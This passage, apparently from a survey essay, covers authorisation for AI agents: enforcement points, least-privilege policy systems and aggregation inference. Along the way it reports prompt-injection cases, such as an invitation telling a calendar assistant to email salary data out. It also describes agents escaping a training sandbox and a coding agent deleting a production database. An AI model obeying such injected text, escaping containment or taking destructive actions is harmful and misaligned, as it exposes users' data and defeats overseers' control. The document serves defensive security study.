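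A capability gateway has some advantages over a package service such as Artifactory. It can be much smaller, since it mainly verifies signatures and compares requests with grants, whereas Artifactory stores files, fetches packages and runs extensions. Developers can examine a small program more thoroughly and can even prove its code correct, as they did with the seL4 kernel. Designers can also limit what the gateway itself may do. If Artifactory had been able to reach only the sites that supply packages, its flaws would not have given the agents access to the whole internet, though a firewall rule could have imposed that limit without capabilities.

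The argument that a determined agent will eventually find a flaw therefore applies to both kinds of system. The better argument for capabilities is that they limit what an agent can do after it breaks in. An agent that gets past a perimeter typically finds broad accounts and reusable passwords. In a capability system, it would find narrow grants, most of which it could not use unless it had taken over the component that issues them.

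### Six places for an enforcement point

Surapani and colleagues distinguish six places where a system can check an agent's actions, and use an example to show why the choice matters. A user asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a request to email the user's salary details to an outside address. The assistant obtains the details and tries to send them.

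A guard next to the model can examine the proposed email but can't trace it to the invitation unless other software supplies that information. A wrapper around the mail tool can check the recipient and refuse all outside addresses, but this would also block emails that the user asked for. A gateway in front of the mail service has the same limitation. A guard in the runtime can connect the email to the invitation and block it on that basis, provided that the runtime has tracked where the text came from. But if a sub-agent contacts the mail service directly, only a check inside the service is certain to catch the message.

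The next table applies the six placements to the PocketOS deletion, in which the agent sent a command straight to Railway's interface.

| Enforcement point | Information it has | What can get around it | Could it have stopped the deletion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beside the model | the proposed call and its arguments | calls by scripts or sub-agents that skip the guard | yes, if it recognised what the command would do |
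| In the runtime | the task, earlier steps and sub-agents | programs outside that runtime | yes, and it could have known that the task concerned staging |
| Around each tool | that tool's arguments | hidden effects of the tool, or another tool with the same access | only if it examined shell commands |
| At a gateway to the tools | the token, operation and resource | direct connections to the service | no, because the agent connected directly |
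| At the sandbox or operating system | files, programs and connections | permitted services that forward requests, and permitted actions with a bad purpose | yes, by hiding the token or blocking the connection |
| Inside the service | the credential, operation and resource | misuse of a valid credential | yes, by refusing or delaying the deletion |

Checks close to the model have more information about the task, but agents can avoid them more easily than checks close to the resource, which have little information about why a request was made. Railway didn't need to know the agent's purpose, because delaying deletions protects customers from mistaken deletions whatever their cause. Emails have no such general remedy, since a company can't get a secret back after sending it.

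Surapani and colleagues recommend combining several placements. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion after the July incident. It still regards least privilege and network separation as vital, but it wants several independent controls for each security objective and warns against treating any one of them as fully robust. Making controls independent is difficult. Three controls that each miss one attack in a hundred will all miss the same attack only one time in a million if their failures are unrelated. But if all three accept credentials signed with the same key, an agent that steals the key gets past all three.

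Checks near the model can also reduce how often an agent starts looking for a way out. OpenAI later ran ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software it uses for ChatGPT, and found that models' tendency to attack its infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. Its automatic reviewer flagged many of the dangerous actions in records of the incident. The reduction is useful, but by the earlier calculation, an attempt still becomes likely when enough agents run for long enough. The reviewer was tested on an incident OpenAI already knew about, so the result is weak evidence of how well it would detect an unfamiliar one.

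### Telling the two explanations apart

The July repairs were an imperfect natural experiment in whether better configuration can contain agents. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it knew about, and agents escaped again within days. But the repaired system still had a complicated package service with internet access, and the new agents came from a model whose training had overlapped with the earlier escapes. The new escapes could mean that the repair was poor or that a perimeter will always have another flaw.

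A controlled experiment could provide better evidence. Raftari proposes running two kinds of test in a simulated company with no connection to outside systems. In the first, the network is sealed but contains weaknesses that an agent could combine to escape. In the second, the agent is told that it is offline but can reach a decoy network, and it should notice the contradiction and stop. Raftari would vary the agents' time and computing budget, whether they can share files, and whether their tasks have solutions.

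Researchers could compare the two explanations by running the same agents against three systems: an ordinary perimeter, a carefully audited one, and the audited one with separate grants for each agent and session. They would need to measure how often agents escape and, separately, how much authority the agents have afterwards. If the configuration explanation is right, escapes from the audited perimeter should stay close to zero even as agents get more time and become more capable. If escapes keep rising, but agents with narrow grants can do little after escaping, that would support replacing standing access. If agents with narrow grants also gain broad authority, for example by taking over the gateway, the priority should be smaller and better-tested enforcement software, whichever design a company uses.

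Raftari has proposed these tests but not run them, and accepts that the more elaborate controls would not be worth having if conventional ones worked as well at lower cost. OpenAI may already have some of the evidence, because its strongest models now continually attack its new training barriers. A public record of those attempts would be informative if it included the failures and the computing power each attempt used.

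## Can anyone specify the least authority a task needs?

A narrower token would have saved PocketOS's database only if someone had known beforehand what the agent's job required. Every capability has this weakness, because it limits an agent only as precisely as someone can describe the task. The agent can't finish the work if the description is too narrow, and a capability based on too broad a description is little better than a role.

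Several research groups have tried to produce these descriptions, by hand, with a model or by calculation.

### Five levels of narrowing

Surapani and colleagues' five levels of least privilege show how much somebody has to know. Here they are for Monday's request to the invoice assistant, "Pay this week's invoices":

| Level | A narrow grant | What its writer must know |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | read mail and make payments, but not send mail | which tools the task needs |
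| Step | no payments until the assistant has collected the invoices | the order of the work |
| Argument | pay £240 to one supplier's registered account | the payee and the amount |
| Data returned | only the sender, account number and amount from each invoice | which emails are invoices |
| Delegation | the finance sub-agent may make these payments but not read the mailbox | how the assistant will divide the work |

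The authority needed for Tuesday's summary is easy to specify, because it is enough to leave out the payment tool, and that can be done without knowing what the invoices say. Monday's grant has to include the tool, so most of the protection depends on the tool's arguments, which come from the same inbox as the malicious email.

Delegation is difficult because an agent usually decides how to divide its work only after it has started. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a system that predicts what authority a coding agent will need for the whole task before the agent reads any files, and sets that as a limit. When the agent later creates a sub-agent, it proposes what authority to grant within that limit. A malicious file could influence how the agent shares out its authority but couldn't raise the total.

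### What agent frameworks check by default

Most developers build agents with a framework, a library that supplies the runtime and connects it to tools. In June 2026, *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined what happens between the model's tool call and its execution in the public code of three frameworks: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's toolkit for connecting agents to its payment service.

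All three restrict the tool menu by default. None of them checks by default whether anyone has authorised the particular values in a call, although developers can add such a check. Stripe's toolkit also lets a company limit the permitted operations and the scope of its key. Within those limits, it forwards whatever amount and customer the model supplies. (The audit didn't cover Stripe's own servers, which may check more.)

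To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a fixed tool call to change a merchant's payout account to an attacker's, and LangChain carried it out on a simulated payment system. In a related test of 27 models, the cheaper models attempted an unauthorised action in about 60% of attacks on average, and the flagship models in about 19%. Companies that choose cheap models for high-volume work therefore need the missing check more.

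The proposed remedy, ScopeGate, is an enforcement point that takes each call through five stages:

1. The tool must be on the operator's list.
2. Each restricted argument, such as an account, must have a value that the operator has approved.
3. The amount of a payment must be a finite number between zero and a set ceiling.
4. Where the policy requires it, the call must come with an idempotency key, a unique reference that helps to prevent the same action from happening twice.
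5. ScopeGate refuses any call that fails a check or causes an error.

Even a short policy can get a detail wrong. An early version of one refused any payment greater than the ceiling, but it let through the special value NaN ("not a number") because NaN isn't greater than anything.

The corrected version of ScopeGate refused all 48 attacks in a prepared set. An attacking model then had 40 attempts and could read ScopeGate's reasons for each refusal. The model produced 29 unauthorised calls, and ScopeGate refused them all.

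ScopeGate also allowed all 10 legitimate calls in a separate test, but ten calls are too few to show that false denials are rare. If the true rate of false denials is *p*, the chance of seeing none in ten independent calls is (1 − *p*)¹⁰. That chance stays above 5% until *p* reaches

1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26.

The result therefore does not rule out a control that refuses about one legitimate call in four. The payment demonstrations also used a list with one approved account, but a real company would have to maintain a list of all its suppliers.

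### Who should write the policy?

Mellafe Zuvic wants operators to write ScopeGate's policies without help from a model, even in drafting them beforehand. If a model could supply or extend the list of approved accounts, an injection that corrupted the payment could corrupt the list too.

Writing policies by hand takes a lot of work, though. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) points out that this kind of control requires a comprehensive policy, and that mistakes in the policy can open security holes or stop the agent from working. Someone would also have to write a separate policy for summaries to prevent Tuesday's payments to registered suppliers.

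Progent, the system that AgentCap's developers used for comparison, has a model write a policy for each task and revise it as the agent works. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice:

1. From the request alone, the model writes a policy that allows only a search for Alice's email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's Slack account. The model proposes adding the tools for this.
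3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the model restricts Slack messages to that name.
4. One of the recent messages contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. The model may fall for it and propose adding the email-sending tool.

A solver, which is a program that compares the rules logically, checks every revision. If *A(P)* is the set of calls that the old policy allows and *A(P′)* the set that the new one allows, the revision takes effect automatically only when

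*A(P′) ⊆ A(P)*.

The change in step 3 passes this test. The additions in steps 2 and 4 don't, so they need approval.

In March, *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objected that hostile tool results could lead Progent to loosen its own limits when it updates them. The solver in Progent's May version prevents updates from doing this unless they are approved. But the solver can detect only that a policy allows more than before. Both expansions in the example come from text in an email, so the approver still has to know that sending the Slack message is part of the task and forwarding the inbox isn't.

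Progent reduced attack success on AgentDojo to 1.0%, and on another test, ASB, from 70.3% to 3.9%. In those runs the system approved every policy expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The low rates therefore reflect how rarely the policy-writing model made mistakes, rather than the solver's guarantee. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, attack success on AgentDojo fell to zero, and only 6% of updates needed approval.

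Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Shi and colleagues think people would also struggle to tell them apart without knowing which tools to trust. A person writing the policy could therefore make the same mistake, unless the company already had a list of trusted tools.

### Calculating the grant from existing permissions

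Large online services already divide their operations into OAuth scopes, so software can calculate which scopes a plan needs. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng et al., 2025) does this for ten applications, including Gmail, Slack and Dropbox. The agent submits a list of its planned tool calls. MiniScope ranks scopes by how many calls they allow and finds the least permissive combination that covers the list. It then asks the user to approve any scope the agent doesn't have, much as a phone asks before an app uses the camera.

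The calculation adds only 1–6% to the running time. It was also more reliable than asking a model for the minimum authority. Three commercial models from 2025 found the best answer 70–83% of the time, and two open models found it 20–34% of the time.

Zhu and colleagues also checked the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to other services. Six of the nine they list requested more access than their functions needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes covering 50 operations when 32 would have been enough. The extra access allowed it to change and delete emails, although the only function advertised in its interface was reading them. Companies could have avoided this excess without predicting unusual tasks, so at the coarsest level, much of the problem is that they haven't worked out what access their connectors need.

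However, MiniScope finds the least authority for the agent's plan, and a malicious email can change that plan. If the email adds a payment, MiniScope will calculate the exact scope the payment needs, and the user will have to notice that something is wrong. MiniScope also doesn't restrict arguments, so an agent with the scope for sending Slack messages can normally message anyone in the workspace.

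The scopes themselves may be too broad. *OAuthHub* (2026) gives the example of Slack's add-on for Google Drive, which has permission to see, edit, create and delete all of a user's files, although it only needs to create files or change who can see them.

Sometimes there is no single smallest grant to find. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, tested this on the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. Let *T* be the set of operations a task needs, *F* a set of scopes and *M(s)* the operations that scope *s* allows. The authority of the whole grant is

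*A(F)* = the union of *M(s)* for every *s* in *F*,

and the grant is sufficient if *T ⊆ A(F)*. A sufficient grant is minimal if no other sufficient grant allows only part of what it allows. Two minimal grants can each allow something that the other doesn't.

Either of two minimal grants is enough to read the description of a project in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service. One covers 286 operations in 10 services, including some that change data. The other is read-only but covers 565 operations in 27 services. A company that fears damage would prefer the read-only grant, and one that fears leaks might prefer the smaller one.

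Xu built tasks from the tables for Microsoft Graph, which covers services such as Outlook and Teams, and about 30–33% of them had more than one minimal grant. Of the Google tasks, 3.2% did. The tasks follow the companies' own groupings of operations, so these percentages don't measure how often a working agent's tasks have more than one.

Xu also had six frontier models choose from lists of suitable grants, and they picked a minimal one in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions. But in 22.1% of decisions, another listed grant was at least as good on all four of Xu's risk measures, such as the number of operations that change data. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant. This would help in a case like BigQuery, where the right grant depends on the company's priorities, but it would make each approval harder.

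### Deriving the grant from the request

Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond OAuth* that finer scopes can't solve the problem, because the right values may not exist until the agent runs. In their example, a user asks to pay a quarter of the balance on a Citi account from a Chase account, and nobody can write that amount into a scope beforehand.

Their system, PAuth, sends the user's request to each service involved. A language model at Chase translates it into a short program and works out which call Chase should receive:

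```
Chase.transfer(user, Citi, Citi.getBalance(user) / 4)
```

Citi signs the balance it returns, so the agent can't alter it. If the balance is $400, Chase accepts a payment of $100 to Citi. A payment of $101, or of $100 to anyone else, triggers a question to the user. The bank now has evidence of what the user asked for, which it lacked in the original invoice attack.

Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks, most of them adapted from AgentDojo. It flagged all 634 unauthorised calls, which changed amounts or recipients, used the wrong tool or skipped a condition. With their original wording, 71 tasks ran without a question to the user. After the researchers made the other 29 more specific, all 100 ran without one.

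Those 29 tasks matter most here. One was to "check and update my rent payment", and the reworded version specified that the payment should be 1200.00. PAuth could enforce that amount once somebody had supplied it. "Pay this week's invoices" also leaves out the amounts.

Sharma and colleagues treat ambiguity as a separate problem and suggest that the agent fill in the details and have the user confirm them. But the agent may take those details from a forged invoice. PAuth explicitly assumes that users review every task carefully before submitting it, so for vague requests the user remains the main defence.

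*AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026), developed at Fujitsu, avoids describing the whole task in advance. It sorts tools into low-risk ones, which by default only read data, and high-risk ones, which change something. If the agent proposes only low-risk calls, it keeps access to all the low-risk tools. If it proposes only high-risk calls, it gets only the tools it named. If it proposes both, the high-risk calls have to wait for a later step.

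A second model then judges each high-risk call from a short summary of the task's progress. The summary draws partly on tool results, so an attacker's text might influence the judge too. Betser and colleagues report that, on AgentDojo, attacks succeeded less often with AgenTRIM than with any of the test's built-in defences, and the agent completed more tasks than it did unprotected. With AgenTRIM, the agent took about 1.85 times as long and cost twice as much.

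These systems leave different work to people:

| System | Who or what sets the limits | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| ScopeGate | the operator | write the lists and keep them up to date |
| Progent | a model, revised during the task | judge each expansion |
| MiniScope | a calculation from OAuth scopes and the agent's plan | notice a plan that doesn't fit the request |
| PAuth | each service, from the user's request | specify the request or check the details the agent adds |
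| AgenTRIM | risk labels and a second model | correct labels that don't suit the application |

### Tools that do more than their descriptions

Even a perfect list of tool calls may not describe what the agent can do. *ACaM* (Santra, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool called `get_weather`. It returns a forecast, as its description says, but its code also reads a file of passwords and sends the contents to an outside server. The agent's model receives only the description, so every legitimate use of the tool leaks the passwords.

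Such mismatches can come from an attacker or from a programmer who changes the code and forgets to update the description. Earlier studies cited by Santra and colleagues found them in 10–13% of cases. AgenTRIM runs each tool and rewrites its description to match the tool's observed behavior, but it could miss an action that leaves no trace in the results.

ACaM (Automated Capability Modeling), published in November 2026, works from the source code instead. "Capability" here means anything a tool can do. ACaM maps every place where data can enter or leave a function, such as a file, a network connection or shared memory. It labels the data as public, internal or secret, and follows the secret data from tool to tool. It uses a language model to help with questions that can't be answered from the code's structure, such as whether a particular test is a permission check, but the model can't overrule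 anything the code analysis has established.

This method can find leaks that checking each tool separately would miss. In one example, a news tool saves its access token in the session's shared memory, and a second tool uploads that memory to a server that stores the user's preferences. Each tool looks harmless, but together they send the token to a server that doesn't need it.

Santra and colleagues tested ACaM's accuracy by comparing its findings with their own hand annotations of 24 agents. ACaM scored 98.3% on a measure that penalises both missed and false findings. They also planted leaks that ran through several tools, and ACaM scored 0.980 out of 1 for reconstructing them, compared with 0.903 for the best method that used only a language model.

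An analysis of 43 real agents without planted leaks found 123 paths that could let someone run code or expose credentials. The researchers confirmed by hand that each path existed and built working exploits for ten of them. They haven't shown that an attacker could use the rest.

ACaM analyses Python source code, so it can't inspect a remote service whose code is secret. Where it can inspect a tool, its findings show that the tool needs its own narrow grant. A capability that lets the agent call `get_weather` gives little protection if the tool runs with access to the password file.

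### The cost of changing over

*CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) proposes a broker for services that accept only an API key or a password. The broker is a trusted program on the user's machine that holds the key. The agent gets a temporary handle for a particular kind of request. When the agent uses the handle, the broker checks the destination, the operation and the form of the data, then adds the key and sends the request itself. The service receives an ordinary request, so it needs no changes.

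For remote logins over SSH, the broker runs only commands that fit an approved pattern and checks that it has reached the right machine. The agent never sees the SSH key. If a broker had held all the tokens at PocketOS, the coding agent there would not have found one.

The broker becomes another component that everyone has to trust, and somebody still has to write its rules. CapSeal also covers only one machine, and Jin and colleagues leave cooperation between brokers on different machines to future work.

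Grants that cross organisations need cooperation from the services. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026) outlines how this could work for a trip from Los Angeles to Paris. The user signs a grant that lets a coordinating agent spend up to $5,000. That agent gives a flight agent a narrower grant with a $1,500 limit. The airline then checks the signatures and confirms that neither agent passed on more authority than it was given.

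For this to work, the airline must already have the user's public key and know how to compare the limits. It must also either risk accepting a token the user has cancelled or check with a revocation service, which slows every transaction. Subramanian and Sengupta think the delay is usually worth it, and I see no faster way to give users a reliable emergency stop.

MCP's authorisation standard only partly addresses how to specify the least authority a task needs. According to Xu, it recommends that an agent start with minimal scopes and request more when it needs them, and it requires servers to recognise that a broader scope includes the narrower ones. This lets an agent gain access to tools and operations gradually. But the standard doesn't determine which of two scopes is better when neither includes the other, and OAuth scopes normally don't specify a payment's payee or amount. A company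 that adopts the standard therefore still needs something like ScopeGate or PAuth to check a payment.

### Approval fatigue

When the software can't decide, most of these designs ask the user. Zhu and colleagues report that, among existing products, Claude asked for approval of every call to a tool server the user had added, whereas OpenAI's coding agent Codex asked only about high-risk actions. Connectors for services such as Gmail asked once, at the start. Frequent questions lead to the careless approvals that NIST warned about, while a single question at the start leaves the agent with standing access.

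Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of requests to a Gmail agent with four kinds of user, ranging from one who always grants permanent access to one who allows everything only once. MiniScope asked for confirmation on 18% to 60% of requests, depending on the user. For a security-conscious user, it asked about a quarter as often as a system that required approval for each type of operation. It asks less often because it groups operations into broad scopes, which means the user grants more with each approval.

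More precise approval prompts can also be harder to answer. Of PAuth's 100 test tasks, 44 needed at least three tool calls and 26 needed at least five. A user who had to approve each call would see account balances and intermediate totals that were not in the original request. Sharma and colleagues expect such users to turn on automatic approval.

Progent's figure of 6% is a share of policy updates, so it can't be compared directly with MiniScope's share of requests, although it looks much better. None of these figures measures whether real users would catch a malicious request.

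### A test of the specification itself

Many experiments avoid the dispute by giving the system the correct permissions. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) takes each task's permitted functions from AgentDojo's reference solution. In *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026), researchers supply the permitted actions and resources for each task. Both are reasonable ways to test enforcement, but a company has no reference solution for a new user request.

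Granting an agent the wrong permissions can block many legitimate tasks without stopping every attack. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) applied a list of permitted tools to recorded runs of 76 AgentDojo tasks. The list let only about 60% of the legitimate tasks through, and 9.6% of attacks still succeeded. A live agent would probably have completed more of the legitimate tasks, since it could have tried another route after a refusal.

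A better test would start with real requests from several companies, including vague ones. Before the agents ran, administrators would each write a grant for every request without seeing one another's grants. Systems like Progent, MiniScope and PAuth would produce their own grants for the same requests. The agents would then do the work, while people who knew how the grants were made attacked some of the agents and tried to influence the grants.

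Surapani and colleagues want evaluations to measure false denials, delays and the burden on users, as well as attack success. This test should also record how much of each grant the agent never used, how long people spent writing and correcting policies, and how often real users approved something harmful.

Ten legitimate calls are too few to establish that false denials are rare. To show with 95% confidence that the false denial rate is below 1%, researchers would need about 300 independent legitimate calls with no false denials. Even a 1% rate matters for long tasks, because a task with ten calls would have almost a 10% chance of at least one false denial.

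If the administrators mostly wrote the same grants and software could reproduce them, least privilege would be largely an engineering problem. If they disagreed even when they were careful, there would be no single correct answer for software to find, and companies would have to set limits based on how much damage they could tolerate.

There is a little evidence that people can agree on the least authority a task needs. Xu reports that reviewers of the FORTIS benchmark agreed on the least-privileged option in 193 of 200 sampled cases. But its designers built each task to have one right answer, and the disagreements were mainly about whether one broad tool was a smaller grant than several narrow ones. Agreement on ordinary requests will probably depend on how detailed the permissions are. Administrators who all agree that a summary needs no payment tool may still disagree about which suppliers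 an agent can pay without asking.

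## Can permitted capabilities be stopped from revealing what is forbidden?

Even if administrators agreed on the least authority for every task, an agent could combine data it reads under several narrow grants to infer a forbidden fact that none of them lets it look up. Checks on individual calls can't catch this, because the company permits every call and no record the agent reads contains that fact.

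### Finding one person among 200

Suppose a company with 200 staff promises anonymity to anyone who reports misconduct. Someone in the purchasing team makes a report and meets an outside investigator in Leeds on a Tuesday afternoon. A manager hears gossip about the meeting and about which team the complaint came from. Managers can use the company's assistant to search the shared calendar, travel bookings and the staff directory, because they need these to arrange meetings, approve expenses and find colleagues. The manager asks three questions:

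1. Who was out of the office on Tuesday afternoon? The calendar gives 12 names.
2. Which of them booked a train to Leeds? The travel records leave three.
3. Which of those three works in purchasing? The directory leaves one.

The manager now knows who complained, although none of the records mentions a complaint. The order of the questions makes no difference to the result, but leaving one out does:

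| Records combined | Staff who match |
|---|---|
| Calendar | 12 |
| Travel | 15 |
| Directory | 20 |
| Calendar and travel | 3 |
| Calendar and directory | 4 |
| Travel and directory | 2 |
| All three | 1 |

This is aggregation inference, learning something forbidden by combining facts that were each permitted. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) treats it as an authorisation problem that would remain even if prompt injection were completely fixed. In this example, nobody has to trick the assistant, which could reveal the complainant by accident in a report on last week's absences and trips by team.

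The manager's inference differs from both a forbidden sequence of actions and a copied secret. If a company bans payments once the invoice assistant has read mail from outside, the rule names two events, and an enforcement point can block the payment. The manager's questions don't lead up to any such action, because the harm lies in what the manager knows at the end. Software can follow a password copied from a file into an email because the text stays the same, but the link between one employee and the complaint doesn't exist as text until someone compares the lists.

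### What statistical databases taught

Designers of statistical databases, such as those that hold census or hospital records, faced this problem in the 1970s. These databases give out totals and averages but not individual records. One safeguard is to refuse questions about very small groups. In 1979 Dorothy Denning, Peter Denning and Mayer Schwartz analysed a way round it called a tracker, which adds extra people to the group in a forbidden question and then subtracts them from the answer.

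Suppose a payroll database refuses any total that covers fewer than five people. A user asks for the total pay of the 20 people in purchasing, and then for the total pay of the 19 who are not the head of the team. Both groups are large enough, and subtraction gives the head's salary:

£820,000 − £730,000 = £90,000.

Query auditing tries to prevent this by keeping a record of earlier questions. When the questions ask for totals, the auditor can treat each answer as an equation and refuse any question whose answer would let the asker solve for one person's value.

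But a refusal can also reveal something. Suppose a user has learned that the highest salary among Ann, Bob and Carol is £90,000, and now asks for the higher of Ann's and Bob's. If that is also £90,000, the answer doesn't reveal anyone's exact salary. If it is lower, Carol must earn £90,000, so an auditor that looks at the answer first will refuse to give it. The user can then work out Carol's salary from the refusal. To prevent this, Krishnaram Kenthapadi, Nina Mishra and Kobbi Nissim proposed in 2005 that the auditor decide without looking at the new answer. It then has to refuse in both cases, so it also withholds harmless answers.

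Differential privacy, introduced in 2006, adds random noise to the answers instead. Let *M* be the program that answers, and let *D* and *D′* be two databases that differ in one person's record. For every set *S* of possible answers, the program must satisfy

P[*M(D)* ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε × P[*M(D′)* ∈ *S*].

A small ε means that any one person's record barely affects the answers. The ε values of successive questions add up, so an administrator can cap the total, called a privacy budget, and stop answering when the user reaches it.

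These remedies don't transfer well to agents. Adding noise works for totals and averages, but a noisy answer to "Who booked a train to Leeds?" would name the wrong people, and the manager couldn't use it to approve expenses. An auditor can write equations for salaries held in one database, but not for free text from a calendar, a travel service and an inbox. The manager also learned about Leeds from gossip, which never passed through the company's software.

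*Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy in agents that work with data, lists budgeting as an open problem even where noise is suitable, because an agent may issue many queries in a session and the budget has to cover them all. Shortening the answers doesn't prevent disclosure either. A well-chosen yes-or-no question can halve the number of candidates, so eight answers are enough to pick out anyone among 200 staff (2⁸ = 256).

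### Two safe sets can be unsafe together

Approving the calendar tool, the travel tool and the directory separately does not, in general, establish that an assistant with all three is safe. Spera (2026) proves this in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, where "capability" means something a system can do, such as searching for flights, and not a token of authority.

The model consists of a set of abilities and rules by which certain abilities together produce another. The closure of a set *A*, written cl(*A*), is everything a system can reach by starting with *A* and applying the rules until they add nothing new. A set is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden.

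The proof needs only three items, *u₁*, *u₂* and *f*, where *f* is forbidden. The single rule is that *u₁* and *u₂* together produce *f*. Then:

- cl({*u₁*}) = {*u₁*}, which is safe;
- cl({*u₂*}) = {*u₂*}, which is safe;
- cl({*u₁*, *u₂*}) = {*u₁*, *u₂*, *f*}, which is unsafe.

Two sets of capabilities that are each safe can become unsafe together only if some rule has more than one prerequisite. If every rule had just one, one of the two sets could already reach alone anything the combined set could reach.

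Spera acknowledges that the mathematical fact was already known and that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades. The paper's more useful contribution is its account of minimal unsafe sets, which are sets of abilities that are unsafe together but become safe if any one is removed. A group of agents is unsafe exactly when its combined abilities include one of these sets, so a company with the full list could check a new group quickly. In the complaint example, the only minimal unsafe set is access to the calendar, travel and directory records together.

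Spera also claims that deciding whether a given set is minimal and unsafe is coNP-complete, which would mean that there is probably no fast general method. This appears to be a mistake. A program can check a set by computing the closure of the whole set, then the closure with each member left out in turn, and Spera's own algorithm does each computation quickly. The list of minimal unsafe sets can still be too long to be practical. Suppose the company's door-badge logs also show who was out, expense claims also show who went to Leeds, and email signatures also show who works in purchasing. Each of the three facts then has two sources, which gives 2³ = 8 minimal unsafe sets. A secret that depended on 20 such facts would have over a million.

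To find out how common joint requirements are, Spera examined 900 records of multi-tool tasks from two public datasets. In 383 of them (42.6%), at least one step needed several earlier results together. For most of the records, a program inferred these requirements, and two people checked a sample. The 42.6% figure shows that the structure behind the theorem is common in tool use, but it doesn't measure danger, because a step that needs both a fare and a visa check before it books a flight counts the same as one that exposes a complainant. Spera plans to repeat the study on two more datasets.

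### Experiments with divided secrets

Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, tested whether agents give away the pieces of a secret. They wrote 119 synthetic scenarios in which several agents each hold one table of harmless facts. In one scenario, the first agent can match customer numbers to names, the second has each customer's purchases, and the third has insurance claims. Together, the tables show that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test, so he may be worried about his heart. This conclusion could be wrong, since he may have bought them for a parent, but it could still harm him if an insurer believed it.

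An attacking model, Qwen3-32B, questioned the agents one at a time. The researchers gave it a correct plan, so the test measured whether the agents would hand over the pieces and not whether an attacker could work out what to ask. They compared several defences, including these three:

- ordinary step-by-step reasoning about each question;
- reasoning about what the questioner might be trying to learn;
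- a shared vote, in which the agents pool their records of the questions so far and any one of them can block an answer.

| Defending model and defence | Secrets kept | Harmless questions answered | Both, in matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, ordinary reasoning | 31.1% | 68.9% | 21.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, questioner's aim | 88.8% | 57.1% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, shared vote | 86.5% | 70.2% | 52.9% |
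| Gemini 2.5 Pro, ordinary reasoning | 34.1% | 65.9% | 20.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, questioner's aim | 96.6% | 52.9% | 50.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, shared vote | 89.9% | 69.7% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5, ordinary reasoning | 70.5% | 63.6% | 44.3% |
| GPT-5, questioner's aim | 94.2% | 61.6% | 59.3% |
| GPT-5, shared vote | 88.0% | 66.3% | 57.8% |

With ordinary reasoning, Qwen kept 31.1% of the secrets but also failed to answer 31.1% of the harmless questions. Gemini's two figures were also equal to each other. Much of this apparent protection was therefore probably failure to complete the task. The other two defences made a real difference, but even in the best result in the last column, nearly four in ten pairs had a leak, an unanswered harmless question or both.

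In both of the stronger defences, the researchers told the defending agents which combinations were sensitive, information that a company's agents might lack. The shared vote also depended on every agent seeing the same questioner's history, so two colleagues could weaken it by dividing the questions between them.

*Semantic Intent Fragmentation* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single request led a coordinating agent to write a plan that broke company policy in 10 of 14 scenarios (71%). In one, a user asks for customer account data to sync continuously to an online dashboard so that board members can see it on their own devices. The agent divides the job into extracting the records, reformatting them and publishing them with automatic updates. The plan puts personal data on an outside service without the approval the policy requires.

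Most of these cases are not aggregation inference. The dashboard plan moves data that the company already regards as sensitive, so the labels in CaMeL or FIDES could in principle stop it. Only three of the 14 scenarios involve combining personnel records. Ahad and colleagues counted two of those as successful attacks, and in one of them, a judge model could detect the problem in a single step.

The claim that every step looked harmless is also weaker than it sounds. A plan counted as an attack only if its steps passed two general content filters, which are poorly suited to detecting breaches of a company's data policy. Another filter flagged 16 of the 42 steps, though it also flagged 7 of 24 harmless ones. A language model that examined each plan's steps separately found a violation in all 14 plans. The experiment therefore shows that the chosen filters missed the violations, not that checking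 each step separately could never find them.

Ahad and colleagues propose a verifier that examines the whole plan before any agent starts work. They report that the verifier and a set of data-flow rules together detected all ten attacks. But they counted a plan as an attack only if this same verifier had flagged it, so it could hardly have missed one. An earlier judge had rated 14 plans as policy violations, and the four that the verifier was uncertain about were left out of the count. The study also simulated the agents with prompted models and did not test a live system.

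Work by Li (2026), which Tallam describes, gives better evidence that agents can infer identities. Agents with web search linked anonymised interviews to particular people by splitting the job into searches that each seemed harmless. An employer's access controls can't prevent this, because the agents find the missing information on the open web.

### Banning combinations of capabilities

Surapani and colleagues name limits on aggregation as one of the two main unresolved gaps in authorisation for agents. The most direct approach is to forbid an agent from holding certain capabilities together, as AgentCap's policies do for listed groups. AgentCap's ban counts only capabilities the agent already holds in the same session.

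In one of Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's own test scenarios, AgentCap blocked both of the forbidden combinations that an agent attempted. The check took a median of 0.6 microseconds. AgentCap's program for checking policies also lists which capabilities an agent may hold together. The banking policy has 11 capabilities, which make

11 × 10 / 2 = 55 pairs.

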